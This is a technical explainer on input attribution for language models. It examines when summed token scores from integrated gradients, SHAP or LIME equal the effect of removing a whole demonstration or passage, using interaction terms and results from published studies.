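# Why summed token saliency scores can misstate the importance of a whole example

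## From token scores to a score for a whole example

Input attribution methods explain one output of a machine learning model by scoring how much each piece of the input contributed to it. For language models, the pieces are usually tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that the model splits text into. But people often want to know the importance of something larger, such as a passage that a search system retrieved or a worked example at the start of a prompt. A common shortcut is to add up the scores of the tokens inside it. This sum is easy to compute, but it does not always equal the change in the output when someone deletes the whole block.

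*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives a ten-shot prompt, meaning one with ten demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs an English word with a digit: *they* 6, *not* 3, *I* 5, *tell* 7, *them* 6, *were* 6, *at* 0, *yes* 1, *right* 9 and *say* 3. An eleventh line repeats *they* and leaves the digit blank. The correct answer is 6, and the question is which demonstration produced it.

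A person would point to the first line, the only one that pairs *they* with anything. But *them* and *were* are also paired with 6, so their lines may have made the model more likely to predict 6, while the seven lines with other digits may have made it less likely to. Every line repeats the labels "Input" and "Output", which helps show that a digit should come next.

### Examples, tokens and the output score

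Here, an *example* is any self-contained block of the input whose importance we want to measure, such as one of those ten lines, a retrieved passage or a paragraph. Let $N$ be the set of all tokens in the input and $E$ the set of tokens in one example. A *token score* $\phi_i$ is the number an attribution method assigns to token $i$ for one output. For most methods, it can be positive (the token pushed the output up) or negative (the token pushed it down).

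"The output" here has to be a single number, and researchers choose different ones. Ye and colleagues use the probability the model gives to the answer token, and for some of their methods they subtract the probability of a "foil", the answer a rival rule would have given. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) aims to explain whole generated texts, so it averages the log-probability over all the output tokens when probabilities are available. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit (the raw number a model computes before converting to probabilities) of the first answer token.

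Whether token contributions add up can depend on whether they are measured in probability or log-probability. Suppose two tokens each double the probability of the answer, so that it is 0.8 with both present, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.2 with neither. Removing one token lowers the log-probability by log 2, and removing both lowers it by exactly twice that. Removing one token lowers the probability by 0.4, but removing both lowers it by only 0.6.

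Write $v(S)$ for the output score when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. *Whole-example ablation* then means removing all the tokens of an example at once and recording

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus E).$$

When researchers repeat this for each example in turn, they also call it leave-one-out. The result is the example's *net effect*, the change in output after its helpful and harmful parts offset each other.

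Studies remove tokens in different ways. Ye and colleagues block attention to the erased tokens in every layer of the network, which leaves the remaining tokens at their original positions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the text with a mask token or with words that another language model proposes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), distinguishes three definitions of $v(S)$, which fill the gaps with one fixed reference input, average over many reference inputs, or average over inputs that are plausible given the remaining features. The two averages agree only if the features are statistically independent, and the words of a sentence are not. So two studies that both report "the effect of removing the passage" may have measured different quantities.

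### How integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME score a token

Integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The user first picks a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input that should carry no signal. For text they recommend replacing every token's embedding (the vector of numbers by which the token enters the model) with zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and collects the gradient, the rate at which the output score $F$ responds to a small change in each coordinate, at every point on the way:

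$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, the integral is approximated by an average over finitely many steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral on most of their networks, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The formula gives one number for each coordinate of a token's embedding, and the token's score is usually the sum of those numbers. Token scores are therefore already sums before they are added together to score a whole example.

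The gradient at the real input can miss a variable's importance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient gives $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ caused the whole change in the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 includes the slope on the first half of the path and returns a score of 1, which equals the whole change.

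This is an instance of *completeness*: the token scores add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline,

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

The proof uses the chain rule. Summing $(x_i - x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ over all coordinates gives the rate at which $F$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate from one end to the other gives the total change in $F$.

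SHAP rests on an older idea from cooperative game theory, the *Shapley value*, which divides the joint winnings of a team among its players. Here the tokens are the players. Line them up in a random order, add them to an empty input one at a time, and note how much the output score moves when token $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

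with $n$ the number of tokens. Take the two tokens that each double the probability of the answer. Whichever comes first adds 0.2 and whichever comes second adds 0.4, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3, and together they make 0.6, the full change from neither to both. That is completeness again (game theorists call it efficiency), and it holds for any $v$, because within each order the successive movements lead from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$ with nothing left over.

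*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The scores then sum to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one. Computing them exactly requires $v$ for all $2^n$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible in general above about 20 features. The ten-shot prompt reaches twenty with its ten words and ten digits alone, without counting labels or punctuation, so SHAP scores for language models are nearly always estimates.

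LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, works by regression. It deletes random subsets of the input, runs the model on each mutilated version, and fits a linear formula to the results. With $z_i = 1$ if piece $i$ is present and $z_i = 0$ if it is missing, the formula is $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, and LIME chooses the coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(v(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

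where $v(z)$ is the output score with only those pieces present, $\pi$ gives more weight to versions close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated formulas. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the score of piece $i$.

In the version of LIME for bag-of-words text that Lundberg and Lee describe, deleting a word sets its count to zero, which removes every occurrence. The word *they* in the first demonstration and the *they* in the final question would then share one coefficient, which belongs to no single example. LIME scores can therefore be summed within a block only if the pieces are defined by position. LIME also does not guarantee completeness, because its objective does not require the fitted formula to match the model's output on the unmodified input, and its penalty can pull coefficients toward zero. Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley values are the only scores of this linear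 form that meet their conditions, one of which is that the formula reproduce the output on the full input. LIME's weights and penalty are chosen heuristically and do not recover those values.

The sum of the LIME coefficients for the tokens of $E$ is the drop that the *fitted formula* predicts when all those tokens are deleted together. How closely this matches the drop in the model's own output depends on how well the formula fits deletions of that kind, which depends on which deletions were used in the regression. Standard LIME deletes anywhere from one piece to all of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' variant deletes only a few pieces at a time, which should make the coefficients more accurate for small edits but presumably less informative about the loss of a long passage scored token by token.

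Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, is the same regression with the penalty removed and one particular choice of weights,

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of pieces present. The weight is infinite for the empty input and for the full one. Software handles this by imposing $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$ as hard constraints. A run with far too few samples therefore still produces scores with exactly the right total, however badly it has estimated the individual ones.

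Among the alternatives that need less compute, raw gradients do not satisfy completeness, and Sarpong and Commey note that multiplying the gradient by the input satisfies it only when the model is linear. Deleting tokens one at a time does not satisfy it either. In the doubling case, the two separate drops in probability add up to 0.8, but the total change is 0.6.

### Ways of combining token scores

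Given a score for every token, there are several ways to get one number for an example.

| Rule | Score of example $E$ | What happens to the token scores |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | $\sum_{i \in E} \phi_i$ | Positive and negative tokens offset each other |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{\lvert E\rvert}\sum_{i \in E} \phi_i$ | They still offset each other, and many uninformative tokens dilute a few strong ones |
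| Sum of absolute values | $\sum_{i \in E} \lvert\phi_i\rvert$ | Nothing offsets, and the direction of the effect disappears |
| Summed gradient norm | $\sum_{i \in E} \lVert\nabla_{x_i} F\rVert_1$ | Measures local sensitivity only, with no sign and no baseline |
| Maximum | $\max_{i \in E} \phi_i$ | One token decides, and the rest have no influence |

Published work has not settled on one rule for combining token scores into a score for a whole example. Ye and colleagues use the sum in their main experiments and the maximum in an appendix. One of their token scores is the gradient norm, which adds up the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. These scores are never negative, so tokens cannot offset each other in the sum. Integrated gradients scores are signed, so they can. Some sentence-level studies of language models average token scores, and others sum them. Sun and colleagues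 sort all tokens from the highest score to the lowest, keep the top $k$, and judge a document by the average rank of its tokens in that list. Strongly negative tokens rank near the bottom, so they usually drop out. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution for language models, recommends aggregating by sentence or entity for inputs longer than about a thousand tokens, but does not specify a rule.

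Scoring larger units from the start also avoids the aggregation step. Monteiro Paes and colleagues split the input into paragraphs or sentences, delete or keep each one as a single piece, and go down to phrases or words only where someone wants the detail. If each of ten demonstrations is treated as one player, there are 1,024 subsets, few enough to compute the exact *group Shapley value* of each demonstration. In another appendix, Ye and colleagues average the embeddings of an example's tokens into one vector and compute an attribution score for that vector. In their main comparison, the ablation method erases the whole demonstration, while the scores from every gradient method are summed over tokens.

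When an output has more than one token, scores can also be summed over the *output* tokens, which is easy to confuse with summing over the *input* tokens. PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software, produces a separate set of input-token scores for each output token. (It gives all the input tokens in a cluster the same score, so its "token scores" are really scores of spans.) Monteiro Paes and colleagues add these sets together to explain a whole generated text. Shapley values are provably linear in the function being explained, so the sums are exactly the Shapley values for the total log-probability of the output. No comparable general theorem connects the sum over an input example's tokens to the effect of ablating that example.

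### Net effect and use

People disagree about the rules partly because they disagree, often without saying so, about what question the score should answer. For example, the last demonstration pairs *say* with 3. Its layout helps the model see that a digit should follow, which raises the probability of 6 along with the other digits. But its actual digit is 3, which may lower the probability of 6. If the two influences are about equal, the demonstration's net effect is close to zero and deleting it changes almost nothing, even though the model used both its layout and its digit.

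How much an answer would change without an example can differ from how much the model drew on that example, so no single number can measure both. Someone deciding which retrieved passages to drop to save money needs the first quantity, the net effect. Someone checking whether a confidential document influenced an answer needs the second, because the document may have influenced the answer even if its effects cancelled out. A signed sum is meant to estimate the net effect, while a sum of absolute values is at least an attempt to measure how much the model used the example.

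Net effect is better defined than use. It equals $v(N) - v(N \setminus E)$ once the researcher has chosen an output score and a way of removing text. Use has no agreed formula, and the sum of the absolute token scores is a rough substitute that also counts any noise in them.

This distinction arises in Ye and colleagues' own tasks. In most of them, a single demonstration settles which of two rules is correct, but only when compared with another demonstration. Deleting the decisive demonstration makes the question ambiguous, while deleting any one of the others does not, so only the decisive one should matter when importance is measured by net effect. But a model that makes the comparison must have used at least two demonstrations. Ye and colleagues therefore report two measures of success, one that requires the decisive demonstration to rank first and one that accepts first or second place.

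### What completeness guarantees

People trust sums despite these problems mostly because of completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits it with grounding "the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions", and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) likewise argues that it lets one interpret each score as a portion of the change in output. It then seems natural to add portions together, as Sundararajan and colleagues do in their original paper. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given biological target, they add up the scores of all bonded pairs of atoms and report that these pairs contribute 46% of the prediction, while all other pairs contribute −3%. They justify this by noting that the scores add up to the final prediction.

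They do, but only over the whole input. Call the ten demonstrations $E_1, \dots, E_{10}$, the final question $Q$, and the summed score of a block $s(\cdot)$. Completeness then gives

$$s(E_1) + \dots + s(E_{10}) + s(Q) = v(N) - v(\varnothing),$$

with the baseline in the role of the empty input. That is one equation with eleven unknowns. It would pin down the score of an example only if the example were the entire input, in which case the right-hand side would also be its whole-example ablation. For anything smaller, agreement with ablation depends on how the model combines the tokens.

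An example from Sundararajan and colleagues illustrates the gap. Let the output be the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. The two numbers could stand for passages that each supply half of an argument, where the answer is only as strong as the weaker half. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller number at every point of the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, because neither variable raises the output without the other. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective", but neither pair matches ablation for both variables. Removing either variable lowers the output to 0, so each has a net effect of 1, and the two effects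 add up to twice the total change.

Changing the baseline can also change the split, even when the method and the total stay the same. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From a baseline of $(0, 0)$, each variable gets ½. From a baseline of $(1, 0)$, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 in both cases, and each set of scores is correct for the baseline used.

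Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference between input and baseline, and to use more integration steps if they do not. This check can detect a badly approximated integral, but not a wrong division of credit between demonstrations, because moving credit from one demonstration to another does not change the total.

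## What can be proved about adding token scores

Completeness fixes the total of the token scores but not how that total is divided among examples. Whether an example's summed score equals the effect of ablating the whole example depends on which tokens the model uses together. This dependence can be stated exactly by splitting the output score into one term for each set of tokens. Each way of scoring an example is then a rule for how much of each term the example gets.

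### Splitting the output into interaction terms

For each set of tokens $T$, let $m(T)$ be the part of the output score that appears only when all the tokens in $T$ are present. The output on any subset $S$ is the sum of the terms that fit inside it:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

Every $v$ has exactly one decomposition of this kind. The empty input gives $m(\varnothing) = v(\varnothing)$, a single token gives $m(\{i\}) = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, and a pair gives

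$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

Extending this to larger sets gives $m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$. The decomposition holds for any model. It has $2^n$ terms for $n$ tokens, so it is infeasible to compute for a real prompt, but it is useful for proofs.

For the two tokens that each double the probability of the answer, the empty input contributes 0.2, each token contributes 0.2 by itself, and the pair contributes another $0.8 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.2$. In log-probability the pair term is zero, so a result about sums proved in one unit may not hold in the other.

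### Four scores for the same example

The whole input can be divided into non-overlapping blocks, such as the ten demonstrations and the final question of the ten-shot prompt. Let $k(T)$ be the number of blocks that contain at least one token of $T$. A term *crosses* blocks if $k(T) > 1$. The next step is to find how much of each term one block $E$ receives.

For Shapley values, imagine an output that equals $m(T)$ when all of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. As the tokens arrive in random order, this output moves only once, when the last token of $T$ arrives. Each token of $T$ comes last equally often, so each gets $m(T)/|T|$. Shapley values are linear in the function being explained, so the scores for all the terms simply add up, and the summed score of the block is

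$$s(E) = \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} \frac{|T \cap E|}{|T|}\, m(T).$$

The same argument gives the group Shapley value if whole blocks arrive instead of single tokens. The output changes when the last of the $k(T)$ blocks arrives, so each of these blocks gets $m(T)/k(T)$, however many tokens of $T$ it contains.

Ablating the whole example removes every term that has any token in $E$, because a term contributes only when all its tokens are present, and the ablation counts each of those terms in full. One can also present $E$ alone and measure $v(E) - v(\varnothing)$, which counts only the terms whose tokens are all in $E$.

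To see how far a summed token score can diverge from the importance of the whole example, suppose the ten-shot prompt contains one interaction among three tokens: *they* and 6 in the first demonstration, and *they* in the question. Copying the digit raises the probability of 6 only if all three tokens are present.

| Score of $E$ | Weight on a term $m(T)$ that touches $E$ | Share of the three-token term that goes to the first demonstration |
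|---|---|---|
| Summed Shapley values | $\lvert T \cap E\rvert / \lvert T\rvert$ | 2/3 |
| Group Shapley value | $1/k(T)$ | 1/2 |
| Whole-example ablation | 1 | 1 |
| Presenting $E$ alone | 1 if $T$ lies inside $E$, otherwise 0 | 0 |

If $T$ lies inside $E$, all four weights are 1. **So all four scores agree for every block if no interaction crosses blocks**, however the tokens inside each block interact. The converse does not hold, because two crossing terms of opposite sign can cancel.

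If the only crossing terms are pairs, a block's summed score and its group Shapley value both include half of each crossing pair term. Ablation includes the whole term and presenting the block alone includes none of it, so the summed score is exactly midway between those two measurements. If the doubling tokens are in different passages, for example, the summed score is 0.3, while ablation gives 0.4 and presenting one alone gives 0.2.

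In general, the amount by which ablation exceeds the sum is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus E) - s(E) = \sum_{T \cap E \neq \varnothing} \frac{|T \setminus E|}{|T|}\, m(T).$$

The summed score underestimates the net effect when the crossing terms are positive and overestimates it when they are negative, as happens when two passages supply the same fact.

There is also a limit that applies to every complete method, including integrated gradients. Adding up the ablation effects of all blocks counts each term $k(T)$ times, so the effects total

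$$v(N) - v(\varnothing) + R, \qquad R = \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} \big(k(T) - 1\big)\, m(T).$$

The summed scores of any complete method total $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ if its baseline is the same replacement that the ablation uses. With $K$ blocks, at least one summed score must therefore differ from its ablation effect by $|R|/K$ or more, however the method divides the total. For the smaller-of-two-numbers function, $R$ is 1 and $K$ is 2. Both Shapley values differ from the ablation effects by ½, while integrated gradients matches one effect and differs from the other by 1.

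### The question is a block too

How useful a demonstration is depends on the question, so terms that involve both are presumably among the largest in the prompt. If the question counts as a block, the condition that no term crosses between blocks almost inevitably fails.

Keeping the question in place removes this part of the problem. The value function becomes $w(S) = v(S \cup Q)$, where $S$ contains only demonstration tokens. The three-token term then becomes a term of $w$ on *they* and 6, both in the first demonstration, so all four scores assign that demonstration the full amount. "Presenting it alone" now means presenting it with the question, and the scores total $v(N) - v(Q)$.

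Keeping the question fixed does not remove interactions between demonstrations. If a model solves one of Ye and colleagues' tasks by comparing two demonstrations, their interaction is a crossing term. The transformer architecture creates other crossing terms because the attention weights at each position add up to 1, so removing one passage changes the weights on the rest. Exact agreement is therefore unlikely on a real prompt, and it is more useful to ask how large the crossing terms are.

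### Where integrated gradients and LIME differ from Shapley values

Integrated gradients gives the same scores as Shapley values if the output is *multilinear*, meaning that no variable appears in any term with a power above 1. Represent each token by a switch $z_i$ that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let

$$F(z) = \sum_T m(T) \prod_{i \in T} z_i.$$

At each point on the straight path from all zeros to all ones, every switch has the same value $\alpha$, so the derivative with respect to $z_i$ is the sum of $m(T)\,\alpha^{|T|-1}$ over the terms $T$ that contain $i$. Integrating over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 turns $\alpha^{|T|-1}$ into $1/|T|$, which is the Shapley weight.

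Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ when a variable is raised to a power above one. For $x_1 x_2^2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$. The Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, since they depend only on the function's values when each variable is either fully present or absent. Ablation gives 1 to each. A language model is not multilinear in its embeddings, so no fixed table of weights describes its summed integrated gradients scores.

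If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each block, then a block's summed score is guaranteed to equal its ablation effect, however nonlinear those functions are. The gradient for a token depends only on its own block's function. Completeness applies to that function by itself, so the summed score equals the change in the block's part of the output, which is the only part that ablating the block changes.

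LIME lacks even this guarantee. If it is fitted without a penalty and with equal weight on every pattern of deletions, a token's coefficient is the average change in output when that token is added, over all combinations of the other tokens. A term on $|T|$ tokens contributes to that change only when the other $|T|-1$ are present, which happens in one case out of $2^{|T|-1}$. So if three tokens in one passage raise the output by 1 only when all three are present, each gets ¼. Their sum is ¾, but removing the passage lowers the output by 1, even though no interaction crosses the passage's boundary. LIME's usual weights change these numbers but don't guarantee the right sum.

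### Summed Shapley values against group Shapley values

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, compare the top two rows of the table for models that make predictions from tabular data. Their *post-grouped Shapley* is the summed score, and their *groupShapley* is the group Shapley value. Grouping 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$, which makes the calculation much faster.

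They see no reason to prefer the sum, because it takes longer to compute and is not in general a proper Shapley value for the groups. That is a fair argument about which number should be called a group's Shapley value, but it does not show that groupShapley comes closer to ablation. In the three-token case, ablation gives the first demonstration a score of 1, while the sum gives it 2/3 and the group value gives it ½, so the sum is closer. For the question, which holds only one of the three tokens, the sum is lower than the group value, at 1/3 compared with ½.

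Jullum and colleagues prove that the two scores are equal under a pair of conditions:

- *Partial additive separability*: the model is a sum of functions, one for each group, and each function uses only that group's features.
- *Group independence*: the features of one group are statistically independent of the features of every other group.

Both scores then equal $v_E(E) - v_E(\varnothing)$, where $v_E$ comes from the group's own function. A lemma in their proof implies that ablating the group also gives this number.

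Independence matters because $v(S)$ is defined here, as in Lundberg and Lee, as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. When features are correlated, knowing one changes the expected values of the others. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Knowing only $x_1$ gives an expected output of $(1+\rho)x_1$, and knowing only $x_2$ gives $(1+\rho)x_2$, but knowing both gives $x_1 + x_2$. The interaction term is therefore $-\rho(x_1 + x_2)$, even though the model only adds the two features. If a study instead replaces each missing feature with a fixed value, such as a padding token, $v$ does not depend on the correlation, and separability is enough without independence.

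The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Jullum and colleagues say that practical cases rarely meet them. To see what happens when the conditions fail, they simulated 10 Gaussian features with a common correlation of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They divided the features into either three groups (of four, four and two) or five pairs, and computed both scores at 100 test points. They then measured the mean absolute deviation, which is the average absolute difference between the two scores over the groups. They scaled every model to a standard deviation of 1 to make the results comparable.

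The experiments used three versions of a linear model: one without interactions, one with products of features from the same group, and one with products of features from different groups. In all three, stronger correlation increased the deviation, and products across groups had no visible effect. Another experiment fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. When the correlation between groups was weak, the deviation stayed small even though the features within each group were strongly dependent. These results fit the theory, because dependence within a group creates no crossing terms and both methods give a crossing pair the same weight.

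The other model, which sums cosines of single features and pair functions of the form $h(a,b) = ab + ab^2 + a^2b$, does not fit. It behaved much like the linear model when the pairs lay inside groups. When the pairs joined features from different groups, the deviation was large even for independent features and did not grow further with correlation.

The weights predict no deviation there. When features are independent, a function of two features, whatever its shape, has no interaction terms involving other features. Under both groupings, summing gives each group half of the interaction term for every cross-group pair in the model, and so does the group Shapley value.

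Sampling error seems a poor explanation for the gap. Jullum and colleagues estimated each expected output from 1,000 random draws, which gives a typical error of about 0.03 for a function with standard deviation 1, and more at unusual test points. They attribute the small deviations that remain when both conditions hold to this error. But the version with the same pair function inside groups used the same number of draws and showed no comparable gap. Judging from the weights, it is more likely that the code or the fitted model differed from the printed formula. Jullum and colleagues note the contrast with the linear model but do not explain it. Until someone reruns the experiment, it is weak evidence that interactions between pairs make summed Shapley values differ from group Shapley values. Interactions of three or more features certainly can make them differ, if they fall unevenly across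 groups.

The simulations also leave out ablation. Even when a cross-group product adds the same amount to both kinds of Shapley value, both differ from ablation, which counts the product in full.

### Set Attribution

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, propose an axiom called *Set Attribution* for the case without crossing terms. If a model is a sum of functions on disjoint sets of features, and each function equals zero for some input, the axiom requires each set's score to equal the value of its function. For $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the set $\{1,2\}$ must get $x_1x_2$ and $\{3\}$ must get $x_3$.

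They show that several existing methods violate the axiom, using the function

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + 1,$$

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The set $\{1,3\}$ should get $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 + 1)$. Two measures of interaction derived from Shapley values, the Shapley Interaction Index and the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index, instead give it the pair term $m(\{1,3\})$. (The final 1 in the formula is a slip, since it keeps the part for $x_2$ from ever reaching zero, but the argument about $\{1,3\}$ does not need it.)

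For example, suppose $x_1$ goes from $-1$ to 1 and $x_3$ from 0 to 1, so that this part of the output rises from 0 to 3. Changing $x_1$ alone adds 2 and changing $x_3$ alone adds 1, so the pair term is $3 - 2 - 1 = 0$. The interaction indices are zero for this set even though changing both features adds 3, because they measure how far the two features depart from additivity, not how much the set contributed.

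The counterexample is therefore not evidence against summing token scores. Integrated gradients gives 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_3$, which add up to the required 3. Tsang and colleagues note that summing its scores within each set satisfies the axiom. Their method, ArchAttribute, scores a set by keeping its features and holding all others at their baseline values. They prove that both ArchAttribute scores and ablation scores are complete over the sets.

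Both proofs require every interaction to fall within one of the sets. Tsang and colleagues ensure this with a procedure that looks for interacting pairs and merges any that overlap. The model's behaviour therefore determines the sets, whereas someone who wants to know about a given passage has already chosen one. If every demonstration in a prompt interacts with the question, merging would probably join the whole prompt into one set, whose score is just the total change in output.

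The scores also diverge on real text. Tsang and colleagues scored phrases in film reviews for BERT, an older language model that they had tuned to classify sentiment, and compared the scores with human sentiment labels for those phrases. Among the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, the correlation with the labels was 0.84 for presenting the phrase alone, 0.74 for integrated gradients (presumably summed over the phrase) and 0.64 for ablation. The labels describe the phrase rather than its sentence, which probably favours presenting it alone. The ranking is weak evidence of which score best predicts the effect of a deletion.

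### Errors over all possible subsets

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, ask how well any set of per-feature scores could do if someone tested it on every subset of the input. They define the *deletion error* for a subset $S$ as

$$\Big| v(N) - v(N \setminus S) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Big|,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and removal means setting a feature to zero. If $S$ is one example, this is exactly the distance between its summed score and its ablation effect. The *insertion error* compares the sum with $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$ instead, the effect of presenting $S$ alone. The scores $\alpha_i$ can be any numbers, so a lower bound covers integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and every method that nobody has invented yet.

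You and colleagues use the product of $d$ variables, all equal to 1, as their hard case for deletion. Removing any of the variables lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores in every non-empty subset would have to add up to 1, which is impossible when $d$ is 2 or more. Finding the scores with the smallest total error over all subsets is a linear programme, and they use its dual to prove a lower bound on that error. They solved the programme for $d$ from 2 to 20 and fitted a curve that grows roughly as $e^{0.665d}$. They present the exponential growth as a conjecture in the later version of their paper.

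For the product, a short argument proves it. The total error is convex in the scores and does not change when the variables swap places, so some best solution gives every variable the same score. Minimising over that single number gives, for even $d$, a total of

$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1.$$

At $d = 20$ this is 184,755, within 1% of the fitted curve.

The total error is summed over all 1,048,576 subsets of the twenty variables, so the average error per subset is about 0.18 on a change in output of 1, and this average shrinks as $d$ grows. The total grows exponentially because the number of subsets does. This does not imply that the summed score of a particular passage has an exponentially large error.

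Complete methods do worse in this case. The scores with the smallest total error are between 1/11 and 1/10 for each of the twenty variables, so they sum to nearly twice the actual change in output. Shapley values and integrated gradients produce scores that must sum to 1, and they give each variable 1/20. The average error of these scores over all subsets stays at about one half however large $d$ becomes.

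For the same function, You et al. prove that scores of zero for every variable have a total insertion error of at most 1, because the output stays at 0 unless the whole input is present. Those same scores fail every deletion test. A method can therefore look nearly perfect or useless depending on whether the test inserts a block of variables or removes it.

To make insertion hard, You and colleagues use a sum of two products. They split the variables into three equal parts. One product uses the first and middle parts, and the other uses the middle and last parts. As before, they prove a lower bound through the dual programme, and the exponential growth is a conjecture from computed cases. The fitted curve is only a rough guide here. It cannot be a strict lower bound, because at $d = 18$ it gives about 139, while setting all scores to zero achieves a total error of 128.

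These errors come from the products in the polynomials, that is, from interactions between features. You et al. attribute them to "highly correlated features", but the polynomials have no input distribution, so their features can't be correlated.

They propose scoring groups of features, which may overlap. They prove that a polynomial with $m$ distinct groups of interacting variables needs at most $m$ group scores for zero deletion error and zero insertion error on every subset. Deleting a subset removes the score of every group it touches, while inserting one counts only the groups that lie wholly inside it. The same rules determine which terms $m(T)$ count when a subset is ablated or presented alone. Group scores work because they keep each interaction whole instead of dividing it among features. For the product of all variables, the only group is the entire input, so its score is accurate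 but doesn't rank the parts.

You and colleagues found that deleting features in groups can overturn a ranking of methods for explaining image classifiers. They deleted features in order of score and measured the area under the curve of the model's output, where lower is better. On the ImageNet photo dataset, integrated gradients was the best of seven methods when they deleted pixel by pixel (0.236) and the worst when they deleted groups (0.561). The same reversal occurred on a second dataset. This test depends on the order in which features are deleted, so it is only indirect evidence about the size of a summed score.

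### Sensitivity-n and infidelity

Two published measures test sums over subsets directly. Ancona and colleagues proposed *sensitivity-n* in 2018. A method satisfies it for a given $n$ if, for every subset of $n$ features, the scores add up to the change in output when those features are removed:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus S) \quad \text{for all } S \text{ with } |S| = n.$$

When $n$ is the size of the whole input, this property is completeness. When $n$ is 1, scores computed by deleting one token at a time always satisfy it. Satisfying it for every $n$ is the same as having zero deletion error on every subset, which requires all interaction terms to be zero.

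Sensitivity-n requires the scores of any n variables to add up to the effect of removing them together, which is much more than a summed score for an example needs. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ with all variables equal to 1, where the first two variables form one example and the last two form another. Each variable has a Shapley value of ½, so each example's summed score is 1, which exactly matches its ablation effect. But removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together lowers the output by 2, while their scores add up to 1, so the method fails sensitivity-2. A method can therefore fail a test on scattered tokens even when its sums are correct for whole examples.

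Instead of requiring equality, researchers usually report the correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output over random subsets of each size. Correlation ignores scale, so it would be 1 even if every sum were half the actual change in output.

*Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does penalise errors of scale. It is the expected squared difference between the change that the scores predict for a random perturbation and the change that the model produces. For the removal of a random set of tokens $S$, it becomes

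$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - \big(v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Infidelity depends heavily on how $S$ is drawn. If $S$ is drawn uniformly from the $K$ blocks, infidelity is the mean squared difference between the summed scores and the effect of ablating the whole example, which is the comparison at issue here. If $S$ is a set of tokens scattered at random, infidelity has the same problem as sensitivity-n.

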